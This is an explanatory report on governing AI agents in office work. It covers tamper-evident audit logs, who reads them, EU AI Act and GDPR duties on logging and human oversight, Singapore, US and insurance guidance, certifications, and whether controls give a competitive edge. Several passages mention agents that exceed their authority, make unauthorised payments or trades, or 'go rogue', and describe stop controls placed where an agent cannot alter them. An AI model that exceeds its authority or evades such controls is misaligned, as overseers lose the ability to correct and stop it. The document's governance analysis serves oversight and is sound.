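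Deletion also conflicts with the hash chain, because removing an old entry breaks the chain just as tampering would. The firm can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the chain. It can then delete the data and leave the hash, so the chain stays intact.

A plain fingerprint may not hide the data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints in seconds and find the match. The firm should therefore attach a long random number to the account number before computing the fingerprint, store the random number with the data and delete both together. Once both are deleted, nobody can recover the account number by guessing.

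Once an account's history is deleted, the auditor can no longer check whether the account changed in the 30 days before a payment. The orchestration layer can partly make up for this by recording the answer as well as the data, for example "account changed in last 30 days: no". She then has to trust that the software answered correctly, but she can test this on recent payments whose data still exists. Nian and colleagues mention similar techniques but do not establish which ones preserve enough detail for an audit.

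Employees also have an interest in privacy. The details that would clear an overloaded clerk of blame, such as how long she looked at each request, also let her manager monitor her all day. The firm could store these details under separate access permissions and open them only for an investigation, or report them only as combined figures for the whole team.

### Who reads the logs

A full audit trail is too long for anyone to read. The firm adds 4,000 entries a day, four for each of 1,000 invoices, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about 11 hours. Software has to do most of the checking. Each night, it could confirm that the chain is intact, that every payment at the bank has an entry, and that every payment above $10,000 has an earlier approval for the same amount and account. An employee would then investigate the mismatches. She should also read a small random sample, because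 the software finds only the problems its rules describe.

Delays in checking the record can be expensive. Nian and colleagues measure this delay as the time from a violation until someone can establish it from the record. If a faulty update disables the approval rule and the agent then makes one bad $5,000 payment a day, a nightly check limits the loss to about $5,000, while a check every 30 days could let it reach $150,000.

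Different readers also need different parts of the record. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, with access that depends on the reader's role. They propose judging such a system by whether each reader can answer the questions she is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. For the invoice firm, the layers might be:

| Reader | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
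| Accounts manager | Are the rules working? | Daily totals, refusals and mismatches |
| Internal investigator | What happened to this payment? | The full record of that payment |
| Outside auditor | Did payments follow the rules, and is the log intact? | Rule results, approvals, fingerprints and a sample of full records |
| Supplier | Why did my payment go elsewhere? | The facts about its own invoice |

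The person who configures the agent should not be the only one who reads its log, for the same reason she should not approve its payments. Access to the log can also be misused, so the software should record who opened which entries.

Some of the evidence may belong to another company, such as the records of a supplier's billing agent that requested a change of account. Nian and colleagues list joint audits, in which each company holds part of the record, as an unsolved problem. Companies can agree on access most easily before their agents start exchanging messages, because after a loss each may have a reason to withhold its logs.

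## What laws and standards require

If a consultant tells the invoice firm that human approval is "required", the firm should ask what would happen if it did without. The word can mean four things:

- Law binds a firm whether or not it agrees, and an authority or court can enforce it. The EU's AI Act is law, and so are the data protection rules on automated decisions in the EU and Britain.
- A supervisor's expectation is an authority's statement of how it reads the law or what its inspectors will look for. A firm may comply in another way, but it should be ready to defend its choice. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act belong here, as do the annual reports of FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers.
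- A contract or certification term binds only firms that accept it, usually to satisfy a customer or an insurer. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, two standards that auditors certify against, are of this kind.
- Good practice is advice that nobody enforces. It includes Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, the 2026 Singapore Consensus and the US government's standards work on agents. It also includes *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government funded without committing itself to any course of action.

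Voluntary guidance can become binding when a customer writes it into a contract, and a court may consult it when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care.

### Which office work the AI Act covers

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is certain regulated products and their safety components. The second, which matters more for office agents, is systems for the uses listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this list is exhaustive. A use outside Annex III does not become high-risk just because a lot of money is involved.

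Annex III covers several kinds of office work, including recruiting, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover systems that assess only the credit of companies.

A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider can exempt a listed system that does only minor work. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. A provider cannot exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

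In the European Commission's *Employment* examples, recruitment systems that schedule interviews or check an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register are exempt, but a system that ranks applicants is high-risk, even if recruiters are free to override the ranking.

Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't avoid the classification either, because the Commission's draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone.

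Many firms will start from a general-purpose agent rather than a recruitment product. If the vendor presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. If the vendor does exclude high-risk uses and a firm uses the agent to screen applicants anyway, the firm can become legally responsible for the provider's duties.

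These interpretations could still change. The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

### Who has to log and who has to oversee

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduce the text of the main provisions.

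| Article | Who bears the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

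Article 12 requires a log that helps people identify risks and monitor the system, but it prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For those systems, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not explicitly require an AI recruitment agent's log to include the approver's name.

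Article 12 also has no express rule against tampering with logs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) says regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Policy may be moving that way, but Article 12 does not go that far. A firm that wants to use its logs as evidence needs better records than the article specifies.

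Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules don't create a general duty to approve each action. A supervisor who watches an agent and can stop it may satisfy Article 14, because the law lets oversight vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The only explicit requirement for confirmation before action concerns remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some uses in policing and border control.

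Approval can still become compulsory indirectly. Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, the employer cannot switch off the confirmation without breaching Article 26. Approval may also be the only practical form of oversight for an immediate, irreversible action, since a stop button would come too late.

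The larger gap is that these articles set no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and do not expressly require anyone to measure the share actually caught. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute, because a reviewer can know about it and still approve a bad recommendation.

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of this detail. The European Commission has requested European standards on logging and human oversight, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. Following such a standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows one the EU has formally recognised gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

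The logging standard is further along than the one on human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national standards bodies as a draft in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither this draft nor a related international standard was final. Serbia's standards body, ISS (2026), registered its adoption of the European draft on human oversight as a new project only in March. Meanwhile, supervisors have begun to issue their own guidance, including the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AESIA.

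### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

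This gives private employers an incentive to launch a recruitment agent before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. That would be hard to keep up, because firms often replace the models behind their agents, and a new model with new tools could well count as a significant change. An employer that relies on the exception therefore needs a record of every change it makes to the agent.

### When a person is involved in name only

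Data protection law already applies to agents that make decisions about people. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who suggests that firms planning human oversight take cues from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). However, a recruiter's review of an agent's ranking can determine whether the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies at all, but it does not change the agent's class under the AI Act.

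Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally qualify. The law allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

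The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. If any click by an employee meant that a decision was not solely automated, a bank could avoid the article by paying someone to press "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores to predict whether people will pay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the court had to decide whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision or had only helped the lender to make one.

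The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender how the score came about, and the lender generally would not know.

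SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but the court's reasoning seems to apply to an employer that runs its own agent, because an applicant is no better protected when the score and the rejection come from the same firm. The court did not specify how strong the reliance on a score has to be. An employer that follows its agent's ranking in 99% of cases is close to the facts of SCHUFA, while one that follows it in 70% after reading every application probably is not. Even a 99% rate proves little without knowing whether someone read the applications, since a careful reader may agree with a good ranking.

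Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The hiring manager in the ICO's example only glanced at the candidates marked red, so the decisions about those candidates count as based solely on automated processing.

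The British law also allows solely automated decisions with significant effects in more situations than EU law does, but it tightly limits those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations that automate significant decisions must tell people about them, let people comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention. A British firm may therefore do better to admit that its agent makes the decisions, and run a good appeals process, than to claim that a hurried employee makes them.

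In both places, the conditions that make an approval a real decision matter more than having an approver. The firm needs evidence that its reviewers consider facts beyond the agent's score and sometimes decide against it.

### Singapore's framework and the division of duties

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance written specifically for AI agents. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

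Unlike the AI Act, the framework directly calls for human approval, and Bengio and colleagues report that it does so on four grounds: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. The $48,000 payment to a recently changed account would require approval on at least the first two grounds. The framework also uses each agent's identity to establish who is accountable for it. In a case study on OpenClaw, the authority recommends running stop controls on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

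The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international meeting that Singapore organised in May. Its main report sets priorities for AI safety research, and a companion report covers the management of agents. The companion report proposes ten principles: least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, resilience to attack, stability among multiple agents, assurance during operation, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. For each one, it suggests who should do what. The split is clearest for the controls that a firm would need first:

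| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Builds checks that run before each use of a tool | Decides which actions need fresh authorisation |
| Auditability | Builds logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning | Protects the logs and sets up alerts |
| Interruptibility | Builds stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop | Decides when someone should use them |
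| Human oversight | Builds the approval screens and pauses | Chooses which actions need approval, monitoring or later review |

Some duties fall on whoever runs the system rather than whoever built it. The operator of the orchestration layer should keep records and oversight consistent when work passes between agents or organisations. Whoever controls the agent's environment should be able to stop the agent and reverse the effects of its actions.

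These principles are more specific about agents than the AI Act, but vendors and their customers can still blame each other. Suppose a vendor builds an approval screen that shows only "Pay invoice 883", and an invoice firm switches it on for every payment. The vendor can say that it provided an approval screen, and the firm can say that it chose which actions need approval. Under the principles, the vendor is at fault for the screen's content, since developers should design for effective review. The firm is also at fault for relying on the screen without testing it. A contract between them should settle who pays for a loss, because the Consensus creates no liability and lists liability as an open problem.

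Many firms will hold both roles. If the invoice firm builds its own agent from a purchased model and a free framework, most of the requirements in the developer's column apply to it.

Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The companion report relies largely on documents published by AI developers and governments, so it shows what they recommend or say they do, not whether those practices stop harm. It also concedes that oversight of each action is "already showing strain" and favours gradually relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

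### The United States and financial supervisors

The United States has no finished federal standard for approving agents' actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which calls for an explicit decision on whether to deploy a system. That decision is a single approval of the whole system before it starts work, not an approval of its daily actions.

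According to Bengio and colleagues, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026 and asked companies how to secure agents. A related federal centre is studying how to identify agents and control what they may access, and NIST plans further reports on security controls, including controls for several agents working together. This good practice is still being developed, but a firm can use it now to design permissions without waiting for rules on approval.

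In replies about those standards, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness. The evidence on tired reviewers supports these positions. But all three companies sell agents, which are worth more to customers when they interrupt people less, so NIST has reason to ask for error rates as well as arguments.

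Financial supervisors have gone a little further. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, has a passage on AI agents. The risks it lists include agents that act without human validation and approval, agents that exceed their authority, and chains of steps that are hard to audit. It suggests that brokers consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

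FINRA's existing rules require brokers to supervise their business, whatever software they use, so a broker whose agent places unauthorised trades could break a binding rule. The report creates no new legal duties and contains no instruction to approve every action, but the broker's position would be harder to defend if it had not considered the report's points.

Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that uses a high-risk system can meet its duty to monitor the system by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. It keeps the system's logs with the records it must already keep under that law. So its financial supervisor's view of good governance matters as much as the text of the AI Act.

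### What a certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Accredited bodies audit organisations against it. An auditor might check that the invoice firm has assessed its agent's risks, assigned someone to oversee the agent, decided what to log, and followed its own procedures.

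The certificate covers the organisation's management system within a stated scope. It doesn't certify that a particular agent is safe, and certification doesn't require the auditor to test clerks with a fraudulent invoice. A firm could pass with a well-documented approval process in which the clerks approve everything. But the standard requires the organisation to monitor and evaluate its own performance. If the firm chose to measure the share of fraudulent invoices its clerks catch, an auditor would have a reason to ask for the results.

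AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Certification combines a review of policies and controls with technical tests that are repeated at least every three months. The 2025 version includes outside testing for tool calls an agent should not make, and requires that the agent's activity be logged and its high-risk outputs flagged for human review.

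Those tests come closer to showing whether controls work. If testers try to make an invoice agent pay a forbidden account and the payment fails, they have evidence about the orchestration layer. But approval also depends on the person who reviews the flagged output, and the 2025 requirements set no minimum catch rate for that person. A certified agent can therefore still rely on a reviewer whom nobody has tested.

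Neither certificate shows that human approvals stop harmful actions. A customer who wants evidence of this should ask for the results of seeded tests, including how many harmless requests the reviewers refused. Neither certificate replaces compliance with the AI Act, because neither is based on a European standard that would give a presumption of conformity.

### The rules applied to two agents

The invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list. If so, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not require the firm to log the agent's payments or have anyone approve them. The firm's other reasons for doing so are accounting and tax law on records, its contracts with its bank and insurer, its auditors' expectations about internal control, and the money it could lose.

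Data protection law can still apply to some of the agent's work, because many suppliers are self-employed and the law protects them as individuals. Paying one of them $40 is unlikely to count as a significant decision. Suspending one who earns most of her income from the firm might count if the agent decided to do it alone, and a person with authority should make that decision after hearing from her.

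The firm could also end up using a high-risk system by accident while trying to control the agent. Suppose it buys an AI system that tracks how quickly each clerk approves invoices, scores the clerks' attention and sends the riskiest invoices to those with the best scores. Annex III lists both monitoring workers' performance and allocating tasks based on individual behaviour. The European Commission gives a similar example of a law firm whose system assigns cases based on associates' past behaviour. Counting missed test invoices in a spreadsheet would not raise the same problem, because a simple count is not an AI system.

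The legal requirements are very different for an agent that screens job applicants. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) singles out this use because employment rules matter in every sector. Suppose an employer in the EU receives 400 job applications. Its agent organises the CVs, checks professional registrations, ranks the applicants and schedules interviews. A recruiter reads the 20 highest-ranked applications, and the agent sends rejections to the other 380 applicants.

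The ranking makes the agent high-risk. Scheduling and registration checks would be exempt on their own, but here they belong to a linked system that influences who gets the job. Scheduling would be exempt if the employer ran it as a genuinely separate system, but the ranking would remain high-risk even if the employer asked the recruiter to confirm it.

If the agent enters service after 2 December 2027, its provider must build in automatic logging and a way to override and stop the agent. The employer must assign a recruiter with the training and authority to disagree with the ranking, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If the employer built the agent itself, or used a general-purpose agent for this purpose against the vendor's terms, it would also have to meet the provider's duties.

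Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. Nobody read the 380 rejected applications, so those rejections look solely automated, even though the recruiter read the other 20 carefully. The employer would have to show that one of the three exceptions applies. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that automated sifting may be necessary when the volume of applications is exceptionally high, for example tens of thousands. An employer with 400 applications would struggle to make that argument.

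The employer could have a recruiter read the rest. At three minutes each, 380 applications would take 19 hours and cost $760 at $40 an hour. The recruiter would need to see the applications themselves and be free to move someone up the list. If she only confirmed the low scores, the employer would pay for her time and still have the same legal problem.

If the agent uses no sensitive data, a British employer could instead let it reject applicants, then tell them it did so and give each of them a way to comment, contest the result and reach a person who can change it. If 10% of the 380 asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 9.5 hours. Sensitive data can be hard to keep out, since applicants may mention a disability or an illness to explain a career gap.

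## Whether these controls give a firm a competitive advantage

The law probably doesn't require the invoice firm to approve its agent's payments, so the firm's reasons for doing so are mostly commercial. Some sellers of AI software argue that good controls also help a firm beat its competitors. Zapier's *The future of AI transformation in 2026* supports this view with a survey of 200 senior technology managers in the United States, Canada and Europe. When asked which governance capabilities would be most critical as a competitive advantage in 2026, 71% chose human approval. Real-time error monitoring came second and audit logs third. In answer to another question, 70% called AI governance a strategic differentiator and 30% saw it mainly as a compliance burden.

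### What the survey measured

These figures, which Zapier published in October 2025, are opinions about the year ahead. Zapier did not compare the sales, profits or losses of companies with strong and weak controls. Its main question also assumed that some governance capability would bring an advantage, so a manager who doubted this could still pick human approval as the most useful item on the list. Similarly, the choice between "differentiator" and "burden" does not fit a manager who thinks that controls prevent losses but do not set the company apart.

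Zapier chose 200 respondents in senior technology roles, 63% of them at companies with 5,000 or more employees. Even if they had been a random sample, the 71% figure would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The respondents probably know what their companies are building, but purchasing managers at their customers would know more about whether controls win sales.

The result suits Zapier, which sells orchestration software. In its press release, Zapier also changed the question, describing the 71% as the share who named human approval their "top governance priority". A company can prioritize something because a regulator expects it or a failure frightened the board, and neither reason implies an advantage over competitors. Zapier does not state how many options each respondent could choose, so some of the 71% may have picked several other options as well as human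 approval.

Other answers in the survey give the headline less support. Zapier asked what would most likely lead respondents' organisations to spend more on AI. Measurable productivity gains came first with 54%, and customer or partner requirements came last with 2%, or four people. When respondents ranked ways to measure the return on AI, improvements in governance and risk came last of six. If customers regularly demanded proof of control, more than four respondents in 200 would probably have chosen customer or partner requirements, although a firm could win customers through good controls without citing them as a reason for its AI budget.

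Only 4% of respondents expected to reach full AI governance in 2026, while 59% expected partial or patchy coverage. Zapier reports that managers who call AI mission-critical were almost nine times as likely as others to expect full governance, but that comparison is based on about eight people. The 4% figure supports the case for an advantage in one way, because a company that achieved full control would have something most competitors lacked.

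### The difference between a useful control and an advantage

In 1991, the management scholar Jay Barney set out four conditions under which something a firm owns or knows how to do can give it a lasting advantage. The resource must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute (*Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, reprinted as Barney, 2000). A valuable resource lets a firm exploit an opportunity or neutralise a threat (*Development of the resource based view of the firm*, Lockett et al., 2009).

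A firm needs a control that is valuable but common, but gains no advantage from it. A shop needs a lock on its door, but the lock doesn't win customers from the shop opposite. Approval gates could end up the same way. Competitors may also find a substitute for the invoice firm's careful clerks, such as an automated reviewer that stops as many bad payments for less money.

Barney has since applied this reasoning to AI. University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* describes his argument that AI will not give any firm a lasting advantage, because every firm will be able to get it and will have to use it. He expects differences to come from how firms use it. Barney and Reeves go further and argue that generative AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to confer one, although it may amplify an advantage that rivals cannot replicate with AI. Both arguments apply to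 any control that competitors can buy from the same vendor, although neither is specifically about approval gates or audit trails.

The case that controls do bring an advantage combines four claims:

1. Controls let a firm give more work to agents, and do so sooner.
2. They win customers who want proof that the firm's agents are under control.
3. They reduce costly failures and the price of insurance.
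4. Competitors find them hard to copy.

The first three concern value. If they are true but the fourth is false, a firm gains from good controls only until its competitors adopt them.

### Whether controls speed up the use of agents

A finance director who doesn't know how often an agent errs will probably keep it away from payments. If she has reviewed several thousand routine payments and planted errors to test whether her clerks catch them, she can let the agent pay small, regular bills alone. A spending limit at the bank also makes a trial less frightening, because she knows the most it could cost.

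The best available survey evidence fits this account. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers" with 1,429 other respondents whose organisations use AI. The high performers attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and report significant value from it. They were more likely to say their organisations had determined how and when a person needs to check a model's output. They were also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most business functions.

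This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. Success may also have come first, since a company that earns money from AI has more reason to write rules for it. The same respondents estimated the profits and described the practices, so a generally enthusiastic manager would rate both more highly.

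Wider use of agents has not yet clearly raised profits either. Large organisations are scaling agents more widely than a year ago, but the share of all respondents who said AI had contributed anything to operating profit stayed at about 37%. A firm that deploys agents a year before its competitors gains little if the agents do not make it more productive.

Human approval can also slow deployment. Reviewing all of the invoice firm's 1,000 daily invoices at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours, which is full-time work for more than three clerks. If a competitor's software can safely limit human review to 50 invoices, its clerks need only an hour and a quarter, and the other 950 invoices are paid without waiting for a clerk.

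Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, which interrupts users less often, the mode's users submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Anthropic does not describe a control group, and developers who turn on auto mode may already write more code or may have a large project to finish. The count also leaves out how many changes were useful and how much time colleagues spent reviewing them. To measure the effect of auto mode, Anthropic or a customer could turn it on for randomly chosen teams, then compare how much working software those teams and the others delivered.

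The 25% figure is evidence against approving every action, but not against controls in general, because auto mode is itself a control. Anthropic's customer examples support this. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished changes in the morning. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were bypassing permission checks altogether, and auto mode's reviewer has since blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so the examples show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does.

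The managers in Zapier's survey seem to want something similar. Only 4% said they would always need human approval for every workflow, and 31% expected AI to manage finance and procurement workflows without human intervention. Many of the people who rated approval so highly must therefore have wanted it only for selected actions. The consultancy Bain likewise describes ordinary corporate approvals as "too sequential" for a company that is changing how it works with AI. It reports that roughly 80% of chief executives in a 2026 survey were unhappy with the pace of their AI programmes. Slow approvals may be one cause, but weak data, poor tools and unrealistic plans are equally possible.

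So the first claim is plausible for controls that let a firm safely stop reviewing some actions, but much weaker for approval gates that send every action to a clerk.

### Whether customers reward proof

A customer cannot easily see how a supplier's agents behave. Two payroll companies may both promise that a person checks every unusual payment, even though one has tested its reviewers and the other has an employee clicking "approve" 300 times a day. A credible certificate or test result could help the better company win the contract.

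Research on an earlier standard provides some evidence that controls like these can give a firm a competitive advantage. ISO 9001 is a quality management standard, and a certificate shows that a firm has documented procedures and follows them. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors among them had faster growth in sales and employment.

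Matching makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms, but it does not prove that the certificate caused the growth. Managers may seek certification when they already expect to expand or to win a large customer, and matching on past size and sales cannot adjust for those expectations.

Ann Terlaak and Andrew King's study of US factories, *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), found faster growth after certification, which operational improvements did not explain. The effect was larger where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers, which suggests that certification helped mainly by reassuring buyers. This result is also observational, but it is directly relevant to AI agents because their behaviour is hard for outsiders to inspect.

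There is much less research on ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, and the results are mixed. This standard is the closer comparison, since customers ask for an information security certificate for much the same reason they might ask about agents. The evidence on factories cannot fill this gap, because a buyer can measure steel parts after delivery, while a customer may never learn that an agent sent their data to the wrong recipient.

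Procurement rules can turn such a certificate into an entry requirement. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. Suppliers need the certificate to win those contracts, but every serious bidder has one, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. If large customers start to require ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, suppliers that already hold the required certificate will have an advantage until the others catch up.

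Public evidence of AI controls is still rare. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge none of these risks. Even among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledge none. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that British annual reports increasingly mention AI risk, but only 4.3% of reports in 2025 did so substantively. Most of the growth came from statements without specific mechanisms, controls or targets.

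The pattern is similar in finance, where supervisors pay close attention to controls. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) looked at regulatory filings from 100 of the largest US money managers. Seventy-five firms disclosed using AI, and only 24 of those disclosed a formal governance policy.

These studies measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A bank may keep excellent controls private to hide them from fraudsters, and another company may publish a policy that nobody follows. Still, a supplier that shows customers its reviewers' catch rate and false alarm rate would probably stand out today. Competitors could publish their own figures within a few months, and the supplier would then keep its advantage only if its results were better.

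Suppliers may also rarely provide this information because customers don't want it or won't pay for it. Only four managers in Zapier's survey named customer or partner requirements, which is consistent with this explanation, though the question was about AI spending in general. Before paying for a certificate, a firm that hopes to win sales this way should ask its largest customers what proof they would accept.

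### Losses, insurance and investors

Controls can save a lot of money by preventing failures, but the saving depends on how well they work. A clerk who stops 60% of bad invoices gains the invoice firm $13,000 a day after the cost of reviews, or $3.25 million over 250 working days. If she stops only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the annual gain falls to $350,000. At 5%, the reviews cost about $188,000 a year more than they save. In all three cases, the firm could truthfully tell a customer that a person approves every payment.

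Lower losses give the firm an advantage only if its competitors lose more. A competitor might already have few bad payments because it uses a fixed workflow that pays only exact matches, or because it keeps people in charge of payments. A fair comparison uses the total cost of each method, including wages, delays, reviews and losses.

Insurance could add to the saving if insurers charged less for well-controlled agents, but many are still deciding whether to cover AI at all. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add the exclusion to commercial general liability policies, which cover claims by people outside the firm. LaPorte writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that US state regulators have approved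 more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies.

If a policy does not mention AI, the firm may not know whether it is covered. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market split on the question, with no clear standard, and warns that such policies could lead to disputed claims. Agents make the limits of cover harder to set. Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), but an agent can cause a loss without one, for example by misreading a supplier's name on an invoice and paying the wrong company.

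Some insurers now sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists the reinsurer Munich Re and several start-ups, offering cover from $2 million to $50 million for annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The wide range in premiums leaves room for discounts, but company size and the amount of cover probably explain much of it.

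Insurers do not appear to have agreed on how to reward good controls. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, interviewee Leledakis said he could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion when insurers assess a customer. He had started to see insurers look for human involvement and for call-back procedures against deepfake fraud. A clerk who phones a supplier on the number already on file is following such a procedure.

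A firm also can't assume that its existing security measures will impress an insurer. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, so it benefits if they believe they need new evidence. The figure is also about ordinary security controls rather than approval gates or limits on agents.

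According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. If combining controls with insurance became common, good controls might bring cheaper cover, but any competitor could buy both from the same supplier. Insurers might also make such controls a condition of cover.

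Even a 10% discount for good controls would matter little to the invoice firm. If it paid $200,000 a year for AI insurance, it would save $20,000, less than one percent of the $3.25 million it gains if its clerks stop 60% of bad invoices. Insurance would matter more to a firm with rare but enormous risks, because such a firm might be unable to sign large contracts without it.

Investors could reward controls too, by treating a well-governed firm as less risky. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks*, studied 16,461 observations of listed Chinese firms from 2015 to 2023. They searched the text of patents for "human-centric" AI, meaning designs that support people and take account of ethics and other stakeholders. Firms with more of these inventions had lower idiosyncratic risk, the part of a share price's movement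 that the wider market does not explain.

Liu and colleagues also compared firms with similar measured characteristics and allowed for delayed effects, and the link remained. These checks rule out some alternative explanations, but not unmeasured differences such as better managers. The study therefore shows a correlation, though the paper sometimes calls it an effect. A steadier share price also does not mean higher profits. Patents are a poor guide to controls, because a firm can patent a collaborative robot and still let its clerks approve invoices without reading them.

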